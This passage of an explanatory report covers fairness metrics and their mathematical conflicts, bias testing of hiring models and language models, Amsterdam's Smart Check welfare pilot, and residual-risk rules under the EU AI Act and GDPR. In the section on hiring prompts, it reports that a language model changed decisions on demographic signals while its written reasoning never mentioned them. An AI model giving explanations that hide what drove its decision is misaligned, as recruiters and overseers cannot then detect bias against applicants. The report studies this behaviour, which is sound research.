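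- Selection-rate parity: the model puts forward the same share of each group, suitable or not.
- Equal false positive rates: among unsuitable applicants, it puts forward the same share of each group, FP/(FP + TN).
- Equal false negative rates: among suitable applicants, it holds back the same share of each group, FN/(FN + TP).
- Equal precision: among the applicants it puts forward, the same share of each group is suitable, TP/(TP + FP).

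Different people will care about different gaps. A suitable woman who was left off the shortlist can complain about false negatives, while a recruiter who finds the shortlisted women weaker than the men has noticed unequal precision.

The *AI Verify Testing Framework* lets an owner choose from ten metrics, but they measure only six distinct gaps. For example, the share of suitable applicants the model puts forward is one minus the share it holds back, so true positive rate parity and false negative rate parity always give a gap of the same size. Three other pairs of metrics are equivalent in the same way.

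Suppose the owner of a hiring application mainly wants to avoid missing good candidates. IMDA suggests comparing true positive rates across groups if a recruiter checks the shortlist, since the recruiter can weed out mistakes, and comparing precision if nobody does. This is reasonable advice about which errors matter, but parity measures only the difference between groups, so a model that finds just 10% of the suitable men and 10% of the suitable women would have a true positive rate gap of zero.

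### Why the metrics conflict

The retailer might want to equalise everything at once. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why it usually can't. Her example was COMPAS, a score that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people high-risk about twice as often as white people. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same thing for both groups. Both statements can be true, because of this identity:

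FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that really is suitable (or really does reoffend). PPV is the positive predictive value, also called precision. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

The identity comes from counting. In a group of N applicants, pN are suitable, and the model shortlists pN(1 − FNR) of them. The shortlist also has (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable applicants for each suitable one. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N unsuitable applicants in the group gives the false positive rate.

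Suppose a model screens two groups of 1,000 applicants, with a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both. Half of group A is suitable, but only a fifth of group B is. In group A the model puts forward 400 of the 500 suitable applicants and 100 of the 500 unsuitable ones, a false positive rate of 20%. In group B it puts forward 160 of the 200 suitable applicants and 40 of the 800 unsuitable ones, a false positive rate of 5%. An unsuitable applicant from group A is therefore four times as likely to be put forward as one from group B.

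If the retailer adjusts the model for group B to close that gap, it opens another. In this table the model finds 80% of the suitable applicants in every row:

| | Share put forward | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Group B, with precision equal to A's | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Group B, with false positive rate equal to A's | 32% | 20% | 50% |
| Group B, with selection rate equal to A's | 50% | 42.5% | 32% |

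Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a parallel result for models that output a probability, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They set three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 are suitable. Suitable people must have the same average score in both groups (call it y), and so must unsuitable people (call it x). Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

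p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to x × (1 − p)/p = 1 − y

The right-hand side is the same for both groups. If their base rates differ, (1 − p)/p differs too, so the equation can hold for both groups only when x = 0 and y = 1, which means prediction is perfect.

The two exceptions are equal base rates and a model that makes no mistakes. Yes-or-no decisions allow a third, in which the model never puts forward an unsuitable applicant but rejects the same share of suitable applicants in every group. Its precision is then 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group.

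A common reply is that exact equality is unnecessary. With base rates of 50% and 40%, a model that misses 20% of suitable applicants in both groups could have false positive rates of 20% and 16%, and precision of 80% and 77%. Many system owners could accept those differences. Higher accuracy also helps keep the differences small: with precision of 95% and a false negative rate of 5% in both groups, base rates of 50% and 20% give false positive rates of 5% and about 1.3%. Bell, Bynum and colleagues found in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that models could often come within a small margin of equality on several metrics at once, even when base rates differed moderately.

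The reply is correct but incomplete, because Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved an approximate version of their theorem. A model can nearly satisfy all three of their conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect, so there is less room for compromise as base rates diverge. An imperfect model can be acceptably fair by several definitions, but if base rates differ much, someone can usually find a definition that it fails.

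### When a group is small

Even on a single metric, the test gives only an estimate. The retailer's gap of 0.04 came from a model that put forward 80% of the suitable men and 76% of the suitable women. If the test data contained 100 suitable applicants of each sex, the 95% interval for the true gap would run from about 7 points in the women's favour to about 15 in the men's. Estimating the gap to within one point would take roughly 13,000 of each.

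Pass marks make this worse because a single applicant can decide the result when a group is small. US employers often use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the reference group's may indicate bias and deserves further investigation. Suppose the model selects 30% of a large reference group. If it also selects 5 of the 20 applicants from a small group, the ratio is 25/30, or 0.83, and it passes. If it selects 4, the ratio is 0.67 and it fails.

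Suppose the model gives every applicant in both groups the same 30% chance of selection. It will select four or fewer of the 20 applicants in the smaller group about 24% of the time, and so fail the rule by chance. If the true chance in that group is only 20%, a disparity the rule should detect, the model will pass about 37% of the time. With 200 applicants in the smaller group, the false failure rate falls to under 3% and the false pass rate to about 9%. A retailer that checks ten separate groups of 20 has a more than 90% chance of at least one false alarm even if the model treats every group equally, which could tempt the retailer to dismiss a real disparity as chance too.

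### Groups within groups, stand-ins and old labels

A model can look fair to women and fair to migrants while treating migrant women badly. Suppose it puts forward these numbers:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Migrant | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

Suppose a system selects 30% of women and 30% of men, and also 30% of locals and 30% of migrants. Separate tests for sex and migrant status would find parity, even if migrant women were selected half as often as migrant men. Testing the combinations would reveal this, but their number grows quickly. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and a yes-or-no question about disability give 80 subgroups. A test with 1,000 applicants would have an average of 12 or 13 people in each, too few for the four-fifths rule to mean much.

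Companies often try to prevent bias by deleting sensitive features, but other features can reveal the same information. IMDA's example is a CV that mentions completing National Service, which in Singapore suggests that the applicant is a male citizen. Postcodes and career breaks can also hint at sensitive features. A company that never records gender also loses the easiest way to check whether its model treats men and women differently.

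Past bias in the labels is harder to deal with, because the test uses those labels to decide what counts as an error. Suppose 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women were suitable, but the recruiters who labelled the data recognised all the suitable men and only 60 of the suitable women. Measured against those labels, a model that copied them exactly would have no false positives or false negatives for either sex. Every metric based on errors would therefore show a gap of zero, even though the model would pass over 40 suitable women. Selection rates would differ (50% for men, 30% for women), but the retailer might well conclude from its own labels that fewer women were suitable. IMDA acknowledges that testing compares outputs with the recorded outcomes, and that somebody has to judge separately whether those outcomes were ethically fair.

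### How to test a language model for bias

The retailer's CV-reading language model writes text instead of giving a yes or no, so IMDA's two tests need some preparation. For the parity test, which compares groups, the retailer collects realistic applications from people whose groups are known, with trustworthy labels and enough suitable and unsuitable people in each group. It also needs a fixed way to classify each written recommendation as "recommended" or "not recommended". IMDA advises running the test more than once and fixing any inconsistency first, because a gap between groups means little if the recommendations change from run to run. The retailer can then calculate the same metrics as for the ranking model.

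The perturbation test needs no labels. The retailer can change "female" to "male" in a CV and leave everything else the same. IMDA also recommends changing indirect cues, such as a mention of caring for children, and changing several attributes together. The simplest score is the decision-flip rate, the percentage of decisions that change. Someone should also read the model's written output, because the model might recommend both versions of a candidate but describe one as naturally suited to the job because he is a man.

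A flip rate can overstate or understate bias. If 50 of 1,000 decisions flip in favour of women and 50 in favour of men, the flip rate is 10% but neither sex gains. If 40 flip, all in favour of men, the flip rate is only 4% but the model is consistently biased. Some flips may have nothing to do with gender. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties between candidates and the model's preference for a particular order mattered about as much as the demographic effects under study. The retailer can check for this by submitting identical CVs twice and, if the model compares candidates, by swapping their order.

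The two tests also measure different things. In Singapore's pilot, the testing firm Asenion examined a tool from Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company, that scores candidates' answers to interview questions. Asenion created artificial candidates who differed in gender, race or both but gave the same answers, and applied the four-fifths rule to the scores. This is a good way to find out whether a demographic label changes a score, but it can't show whether the tool gives lower scores to phrasing that some groups tend to use, because every candidate used the same phrasing.

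IMDA cites differences between uses as a reason for the lack of a core benchmark for bias in decisions. Experiments on hiring suggest another reason, which is that a model's bias can depend on details of the prompt that no general benchmark would include.

### Hiring prompts with realistic details

Earlier researchers gave language models pairs of CVs that differed only in names signalling race or gender, and found that an instruction not to discriminate removed most of the bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) repeated this kind of test with real CVs from the information technology sector. They tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short legal reminder to a long statement of fairness principles, and averaged the results. They then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name and location,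 a description of its culture from its public careers page and, in some runs, an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

In the simple setting, the four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of less than two percentage points. When details about Meta were added, all four became biased despite the same anti-bias instructions, and the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed those gaps, but telling them to select only the top 10% of candidates brought bias back. Gaps reached 15 points for some combinations of model, context and instruction.

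Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description was causing the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted it.

Karvonen and Marks tested whether models still show racial bias when CVs are anonymised, a safeguard that companies commonly rely on. They removed the names and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. Some CVs named a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) and others a college with mostly white students (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges. Colleges differ in more than race, but an intervention aimed only at the models' internal representation of race greatly reduced the gap. This is decent evidence that race was involved and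 that removing names would not have been enough.

In the other, they examined the reasons the models gave. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 CVs when the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so a recruiter who read only the explanations would have found nothing wrong.

IMDA suggests that companies may reduce bias by instructing a system to ignore certain attributes or by filtering those attributes out, and it tells them to test both methods. These results show that the outcome can depend heavily on the prompt tested, since the same instruction worked with a bare prompt but failed once the prompt included a careers page.

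Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the models internally. They found the direction in a model's internal activity that separates two groups of inputs, such as those with Black-associated names and those with white-associated names. As the model processed each CV, they moved its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups. Gaps typically fell below 1 point and always fell below 2.5, while scores on a general knowledge test dropped by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. A retailer that rents a closed model can't do this because it has no access to the model's internals.

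The study covered one profession and two-way comparisons of race and gender, mostly without detailed job descriptions, and the models it tested are now old. Later work suggests that results don't carry over from one model to the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent frontier systems, on 24,024 pairs of applications each, using a method economists had developed to measure discrimination by human employers. The direction of the bias reversed between older and newer generations. Only one model favoured white-associated names, and it also favoured male ones. If an employer had tested an early model and corrected for its bias, the same correction could therefore have made the bias worse after an upgrade.

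The direction of bias may also depend on the job. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of Japanese hiring, reviews earlier research and finds that higher scores for women are widespread. It also describes work in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of advertisements in male-dominated fields. A test also covers only the groups its designers thought of. *Can AI Judge You?* notes that fairness frameworks built on Western categories transfer imperfectly to India, where one study found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, a bias that a test for race and gender would have missed.

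### Amsterdam's Smart Check

These experiments use staged decisions. There is less evidence from systems that affect real people. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits a public employment agency using five years of actual decisions, notes that few independent evaluations of working public systems exist. Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications for investigation, is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists its code and test results.

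Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers were already sending suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. More than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a higher proportion of real errors. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

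*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), republished from MIT Technology Review and its partners Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the city's safeguards. Amsterdam chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual features. The model used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and likely stand-ins such as postcodes. The city consulted its data protection officer, a city commission on personal data and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved.

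The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, also lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment, and training to stop staff trusting the model too readily. One employee would check every flag, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. A company with this documentation could have answered "yes" to many process checks.

The Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but still concluded in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It considered the model disproportionate given that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

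Smart Check's training data had the label problem described above. The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could have picked up any prejudice among past investigators, and the city admitted that the labels involved subjective judgement. More than half of these cases counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of welfare recipients generally.

For its main fairness metric, the city chose the false positive share, the number of people the model wrongly flags divided by everyone in the group. Its reasoning was that a needless investigation is a burden, and every group should bear the same amount of it. This metric is not among AI Verify's ten. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows how much depended on the choice, using the city's first model:

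| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it wrongly flagged (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share it flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse in the first three rows, and Dutch applicants fare worse in the last. On the city's metric, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but they were 70% more likely if the comparison includes only people who gave no cause for investigation. The figures imply base rates of about 47% and 60%, so Chouldechova's identity applies, although those base rates come from the same questionable labels.

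When the city's analysts ran this model in May 2022, they had experts re-examine the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its human caseworkers, which few organisations do. They had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

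To correct the model, the analysts reweighted its training data. Among cases worth investigating, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and among the other cases they did the reverse. The model then wrongly flagged nearly the same share of both groups. In internal tests, it also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city reported in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

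Lighthouse Reports found that after reweighting, the gap in the share of wrong flags grew between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and between full-time parents and everyone else. The city later said that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, but the theorems only rule out equality on every metric when base rates differ. A better model can sometimes narrow two gaps at once, though reweighting did not do so here.

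Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had objected that reweighting by nationality could leave hard-to-detect bias against, for example, women with a migration background. He accepted that the city had used "all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" but still thought the project was a bad idea, because he doubted that past data could justify suspecting an individual.

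The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias returned in the opposite direction. Smart Check was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold set too low, which the city could have raised, but has no simple explanation for the reversed bias.

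The city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable: the model appeared to perform better than the old method, false positives fell, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Both accounts are open to doubt, because the journalists' figures come from tests that the city ran for them on data it could not legally share, and the city failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly.

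Sample size may explain part of the disagreement about bias. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half women and half men. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women could easily be due to chance. Without bias, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same relative gap would be unlikely to arise by chance. The 22% figure alone is not enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

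Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and refine the model. He conceded that the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating". In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

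Amsterdam's stated reason for ending the pilot was that the project could not meet the condition of preventing unintended discrimination with certainty. No bias test could have met that condition, however long the pilot had run. Groot Wassink's decision is still easy to defend, since the pilot had given the city little evidence of a benefit to weigh against the risk. But the caseworkers don't meet the condition either. Amsterdam went back to a process that, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare decisions.

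## How is residual risk estimated, and who decides that it is acceptable?

If the retailer accepts that no amount of testing will stop its CV-reading model from sometimes making mistakes, it has to estimate how much harm those mistakes will do. Someone then has to decide whether to use the model anyway.

Engineers worked out a procedure for this long before companies worried about AI. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which committees follow when they write international safety standards for products, treats risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The EU's AI Act defines risk in the same way. The guide defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, not from all risk, and a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context under the current values of society. In outline, the procedure has six steps:

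1. List the hazards, meaning the possible sources of harm.
2. Estimate how often each hazard will cause harm, and how bad the harm will be.
3. Choose measures to remove or reduce the risk.
4. Estimate again with the measures in place, including any new hazards they create. What remains is the residual risk.
5. Compare the residual risk with the risk tolerance.
6. If it is within the tolerance, a named person signs. If not, go back to step 3 or stop the project.

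The company should set its risk tolerance before it sees the estimates, just as it should set pass marks before testing. Under the *AI Verify Testing Framework*, the company submits its assessment to the people accountable for the system, such as an AI governance committee, and records the reasons for their decision. It also documents a plan for halting development or use if the risk proves unacceptable.

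### Two controls and the errors they share

Suppose the model overlooks a qualification in one of every 1,000 applications, and each error deprives a suitable applicant of a chance of a job. The retailer processes 200,000 applications a year, or a million in five years, so without safeguards the errors would harm 1,000 people. The retailer adds two controls. A program rereads each CV and compares it with the recommendation, and a recruiter then does the same. Tested separately, each control catches 90% of the errors.

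The program misses 100 of the 1,000 errors. If the recruiter catches 90% of those 100, 10 people are harmed. But the recruiter's 90% is an average over all errors, and the ones the program missed may be harder to catch than most. If the recruiter misses the same 100 errors as the program, the recruiter's check prevents no harm, and all 100 people are harmed.

Most real pairs of controls probably fall somewhere between these two cases. If each control misses a share m of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then the share that both miss is

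m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

With m = 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ:

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both controls miss | People harmed per million applications |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 (identical misses) | 10% | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the harm. Some correlation is likely here, because a blurred scan or an unfamiliar foreign diploma is hard for both the program and the recruiter, and a recruiter who knows that a program has already checked the CV may read it less carefully. If the retailer chooses a second control that is good at catching what the first one misses, the correlation could instead be negative, and the number harmed could fall below 10.

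The retailer can measure this by planting 200 known errors in old applications. The program should miss about 20 of them, which the retailer can mix with ordinary cases and give to recruiters. If the recruiters catch 18, the result is consistent with their misses being independent of the program's, but 20 cases are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the share that recruiters miss runs from about 1% to 32%. Even if the retailer knows the program's catch rate exactly, that leaves a range of about 1 to 32 people harmed per million applications.

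The starting figure of one error in 1,000 is uncertain too. If the retailer found no errors in its tests, it should use the upper bound from the 3/n rule in the calculation instead of zero.

### What a risk score leaves out

Companies rarely have precise figures for residual risk, so many score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. This is quick and helps a team decide which problems to tackle first, but the scores can hide large differences. If the lowest likelihood band covers everything rarer than one in 1,000, 10 harms per million and 100 harms per million get the same likelihood score. A rare death (1 × 5) also gets the same overall score as a frequent nuisance (5 × 1).

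Scoring hazards separately can also hide the total risk. If the retailer tolerates 10 harms per million from any one hazard, it may approve 20 hazards at that limit and end up with 200 harms per million.

A more basic limit is that a risk score covers only the listed hazards. Amsterdam's bias analysis left out parents, so a disparity affecting them could not change the city's risk estimate, however precise its figures for the listed groups were.

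Statistics can give a rough idea of how incomplete a list is. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found that the probability of the next observation being of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If the retailer has logged 40 complaints, and 6 kinds of problem have come up only once, the next complaint has about a 15% chance of being something new. This estimate assumes that future complaints come from the same mix as past ones and that people complain when something goes wrong, which rejected applicants often can't do because they don't know why they were rejected. The estimate also doesn't measure how severe the new problem will be.

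AI Verify accepts that every system has some residual risk, and item 4.7 of its checklist covers risks that a company knows about but cannot measure. The company has to explain why it can't measure them (a limit of current technology, for example), assess how much of this risk it will tolerate, and give its reasons. It then tracks them in another way, such as through a risk reporting matrix, regular reviews, or warnings to the people who might be affected. For the retailer, one such risk might be that good candidates stop applying when they hear that software reads their CVs.

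Item 4.7 is useful because it prevents a company from treating "no data" as "no risk", but the company still sets its own tolerance and may do so for bad reasons. The item also doesn't help with hazards that nobody has thought of. For those hazards, other items in the safety chapter recommend role-playing attacks on the system, involving more people in identifying risks, and appointing a reviewer after launch who knows how people actually use it. One of these items also has companies re-evaluate their tolerance "to account for unacceptable risks". A company could use that to tighten its limit after discovering an unexpected risk, or to loosen the limit so that the risk counts as acceptable.

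### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Software that screens job applicants counts as high-risk under the AI Act. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, the firm that built the retailer's model will therefore have a legal duty to manage its residual risk. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online edition of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out a process much like the one in Guide 51. The developer must:

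- identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- estimate the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse
- evaluate any further risks that appear in data collected after launch
- adopt appropriate and targeted measures against the risks it has identified

It must repeat the process throughout the system's life. It must also test the system before launch against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has defined in advance, and consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

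Under paragraph 5, the developer's measures must ensure that the residual risk of each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable". Assessing the overall risk guards against many small risks adding up to a large one.

Paragraph 5 also sets the order of the measures. The developer must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, so it can't simply warn about a fault it could have fixed. Where it can't eliminate a risk, it adds controls if appropriate. It must also give owners information and, where appropriate, training. For the CV model, the developer would first improve how the model reads scanned documents. It might then send doubtful scans to a person, and finally warn the retailer about the remaining errors.

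Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that a developer can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this excludes a risk that nobody can reduce, even though such a risk might be the best reason not to sell the system. Teichmann argues in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) that nobody should deploy a system if state-of-the-art measures can't bring its risk down to an acceptable level. That view fits the purpose of the Act better, but a developer could cite paragraph 3 against it.

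Paragraph 5 does not specify who judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. The developer has a duty to manage the risk, so it judges first, and a regulator or court may disagree later.

The paragraph also doesn't provide a measure of acceptable risk, and neither will the European standard now in preparation. According to *AI Risk Management* (2026), the entry for the draft by the German standards body DIN, developers will have to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". DIN set the public consultation on the draft in Germany for 11 September to 11 November 2026. DIN adds that the standard is not meant for managing risks to the organisation itself. A company's risk register often records what an error could cost the company in lawsuits or lost customers, so the retailer's register could show a very small risk of being sued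 even if applicants face a large risk of being wrongly rejected.

### How much reduction is enough?

Legal scholars disagree about what "acceptable" means in Article 9, and the answer determines how much a developer has to spend.

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable because a developer can always add one more measure. They cited the example of medical devices, where the Commission objected in 2010 to a standard that let manufacturers weigh costs when reducing risk. The standards organisation ISO then clarified that European rules left no room for economic considerations. An industry group for the bodies that certify devices complained that it was no longer clear where risk reduction should stop. The strict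 rule also encouraged companies to hide their reasoning, as some consultants advised manufacturers to keep weighing costs but to do so in a separate document.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the standard of reasonableness that courts apply in negligence cases. A court compares the likelihood and severity of harm with the burden of a precaution and the usefulness lost by taking it. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many accidents, but it would make cars nearly useless. They suggested a compromise from safety engineering called "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), under which a company must generally take every measure to reduce a risk unless the burden is grossly disproportionate to that risk.

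The final text moved partway towards their position. For measures taken through design, legislators replaced "as far as possible" with "in as far as technically feasible", a phrase from Parliament's amendments. But they left out Parliament's wording that developers should "reasonably" judge a risk acceptable.

Suppose the software firm has already reduced the expected number of wrongly rejected applicants from 1,000 to 100. One more check would cost €100,000 and prevent 90 of the remaining 100 wrongful rejections. The firm values the harm from each at €500, so the benefit is €45,000.

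| Reading of Article 9 | Must the firm build the check? |
|---|---|
| Cost–benefit: add a measure only if it prevents more harm than it costs | No |
| ALARP: add it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | Probably, since the cost is only about 2.2 times the benefit |
| Technical feasibility: add it if the technology allows | Yes, whatever the cost |

The result of the cost–benefit reading depends on the €500 value placed on each harm, although this reading looks the most precise of the three. If the firm valued each harm at €1,200, the benefit would be €108,000 and it would have to build the check. The result also depends on the correlation between controls. If the new check misses the same errors as the existing ones, it prevents nothing, and the firm has no reason to build it under any of the three readings.

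There are arguments for and against reading the Act as allowing developers to weigh the cost of reducing risk. The Act aims to support innovation as well as protect people, and legislators deliberately removed the strictest wording, both of which favour weighing costs. However, "technically feasible" does not mention cost, and legislators left out the word "reasonably" even though it was available to them. Teichmann reads the Act as requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so that a developer must keep reducing risk until any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. This is a sensible compromise, although neither "reasonably practicable" nor "grossly disproportionate" appears in Article 9.

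Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts whether the AI Act lets a developer weigh a system's benefits against its risks. EU law on medical devices expressly allows a manufacturer to accept a risk that the benefits outweigh. For example, a manufacturer might justify using an opaque neural network because it diagnoses more accurately than a transparent model. The AI Act has no equivalent provision, which Ebers regards as a flaw because he thinks legislators intended to balance risk reduction against its drawbacks.

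A developer who can consider the cost of a risk-reduction measure can arguably count lost usefulness as part of that cost. This reasoning applies only to choosing measures, and doesn't settle whether a model that finds tumours may carry more residual risk than one that allocates staff bonuses.

Ebers also objects to treating fundamental rights as risks. A company can reduce errors from 100 to 10, but an act either violates a right or it doesn't, and he argues that violations can't be ranked from trivial to serious. This is a persuasive objection to a company "tolerating" some unlawful discrimination. It is less persuasive against estimating probabilities, because a developer that is unsure whether its system will discriminate unlawfully may still need to know how likely that is.

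His point about averages is harder to answer. Companies usually estimate risk across everyone affected, which can hide serious harm to a few. Suppose the retailer's controls leave 100 wrongful rejections per million applications, or one in 10,000. If all of them fall on the 1% of applicants whose CVs use a screen-reader-friendly template that the model misreads, those applicants face a risk of one in 100. The overall figure would be the same if the rejections were spread evenly, so the retailer should also set a tolerance for each group it can identify.

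A court may review these judgements only after something has gone wrong, when an unlikely harm tends to look obvious. Company law addresses this problem with the business judgement rule, under which courts ask whether directors acted in good faith and on adequate information, not whether the decision turned out well. A similar approach to Article 9 would reward developers who document why they chose their metrics and accepted the remaining risk, but it would also protect some bad decisions that were well documented. It is not obvious that directors deserve the same deference here, because they usually decide on behalf of their own shareholders but would now be imposing risks on strangers. *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) argues that the Act unsettles the justification for that deference even within company law.

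### When a company has to consult the regulator

Data protection law takes part of the decision away from the company. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, in this example the retailer, to carry out an impact assessment before any use that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation must describe the planned use, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures to address them.

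If the risk remains high, the GDPR's *Article 36 Prior consultation* (2016) requires the retailer to consult the data protection regulator before it starts processing the data. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, for instance because the retailer has not sufficiently identified or reduced the risk, the regulator must give written advice within eight weeks, and can extend that deadline by six weeks. It can also use its other powers, including banning the processing.

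Article 36 refers to a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller", which could mean that a company must consult the regulator even if its measures would deal with the risk. In practice, the duty applies to the risk that remains after those measures. Poland's regulator, for example, expects a request for consultation when a company concludes that it can't reduce a high risk by reasonable means, given the available technology and the cost.

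Companies seem to reach that conclusion very rarely. Osiej and Czarnecki (2020), in *The requests for prior consultation*, asked European regulators how many requests they had received. By October 2020, more than two years after the GDPR took effect, the answers included:

| Country | Requests for prior consultation |
|---|---|
| Finland | 90 |
| Croatia | 35 |
| Sweden | 30 |
| United Kingdom | 10 |
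| Latvia | 5 |
| Iceland | 5 |
| Germany | 1 |

The Polish regulator had not given advice on any request. The first, from October 2018, failed on formal grounds, including an incorrect power of attorney, and others turned out to be ordinary legal questions.

These figures are old and cover only the regulators that replied, but the differences between countries are too large for the amount of risky processing to explain. Finland is unlikely to have had 90 times as many high residual risks as Germany. Osiej and Czarnecki suggest that companies assessed risks poorly, disliked giving the regulator details of their plans, or feared a fine. Finland had issued 5 fines and Germany 26, which fits the last explanation, but the UK doesn't fit it, because it had issued only 3 fines and received 10 requests.

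The design of the rule may also contribute, because the company itself decides whether the remaining risk is "high". If it decides on "medium", it avoids a delay of up to 14 weeks and a possible ban. Some of those "medium" ratings are surely honest, since the assessment is supposed to prompt companies to reduce their risks, but we can't tell how many from the number of requests.

### Those who accept the risk and those who bear it

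In the CV model example, the software firm and the retailer decide how many wrongful rejections are acceptable, but the applicants bear them. The firm saves €100,000 by leaving out the extra check and loses very little if 90 more people fail to get an interview. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that commercial developers have an interest in resolving doubts in favour of lower costs. They cite Google's announcement, made to avoid losing ground to OpenAI, that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to take.

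Rejecting the model would harm more applicants than using it if tired recruiters overlook more qualifications than the model does. This possibility is a good reason to measure how well the existing process works, as Amsterdam did, but it doesn't give the retailer a right to decide on the applicants' behalf.

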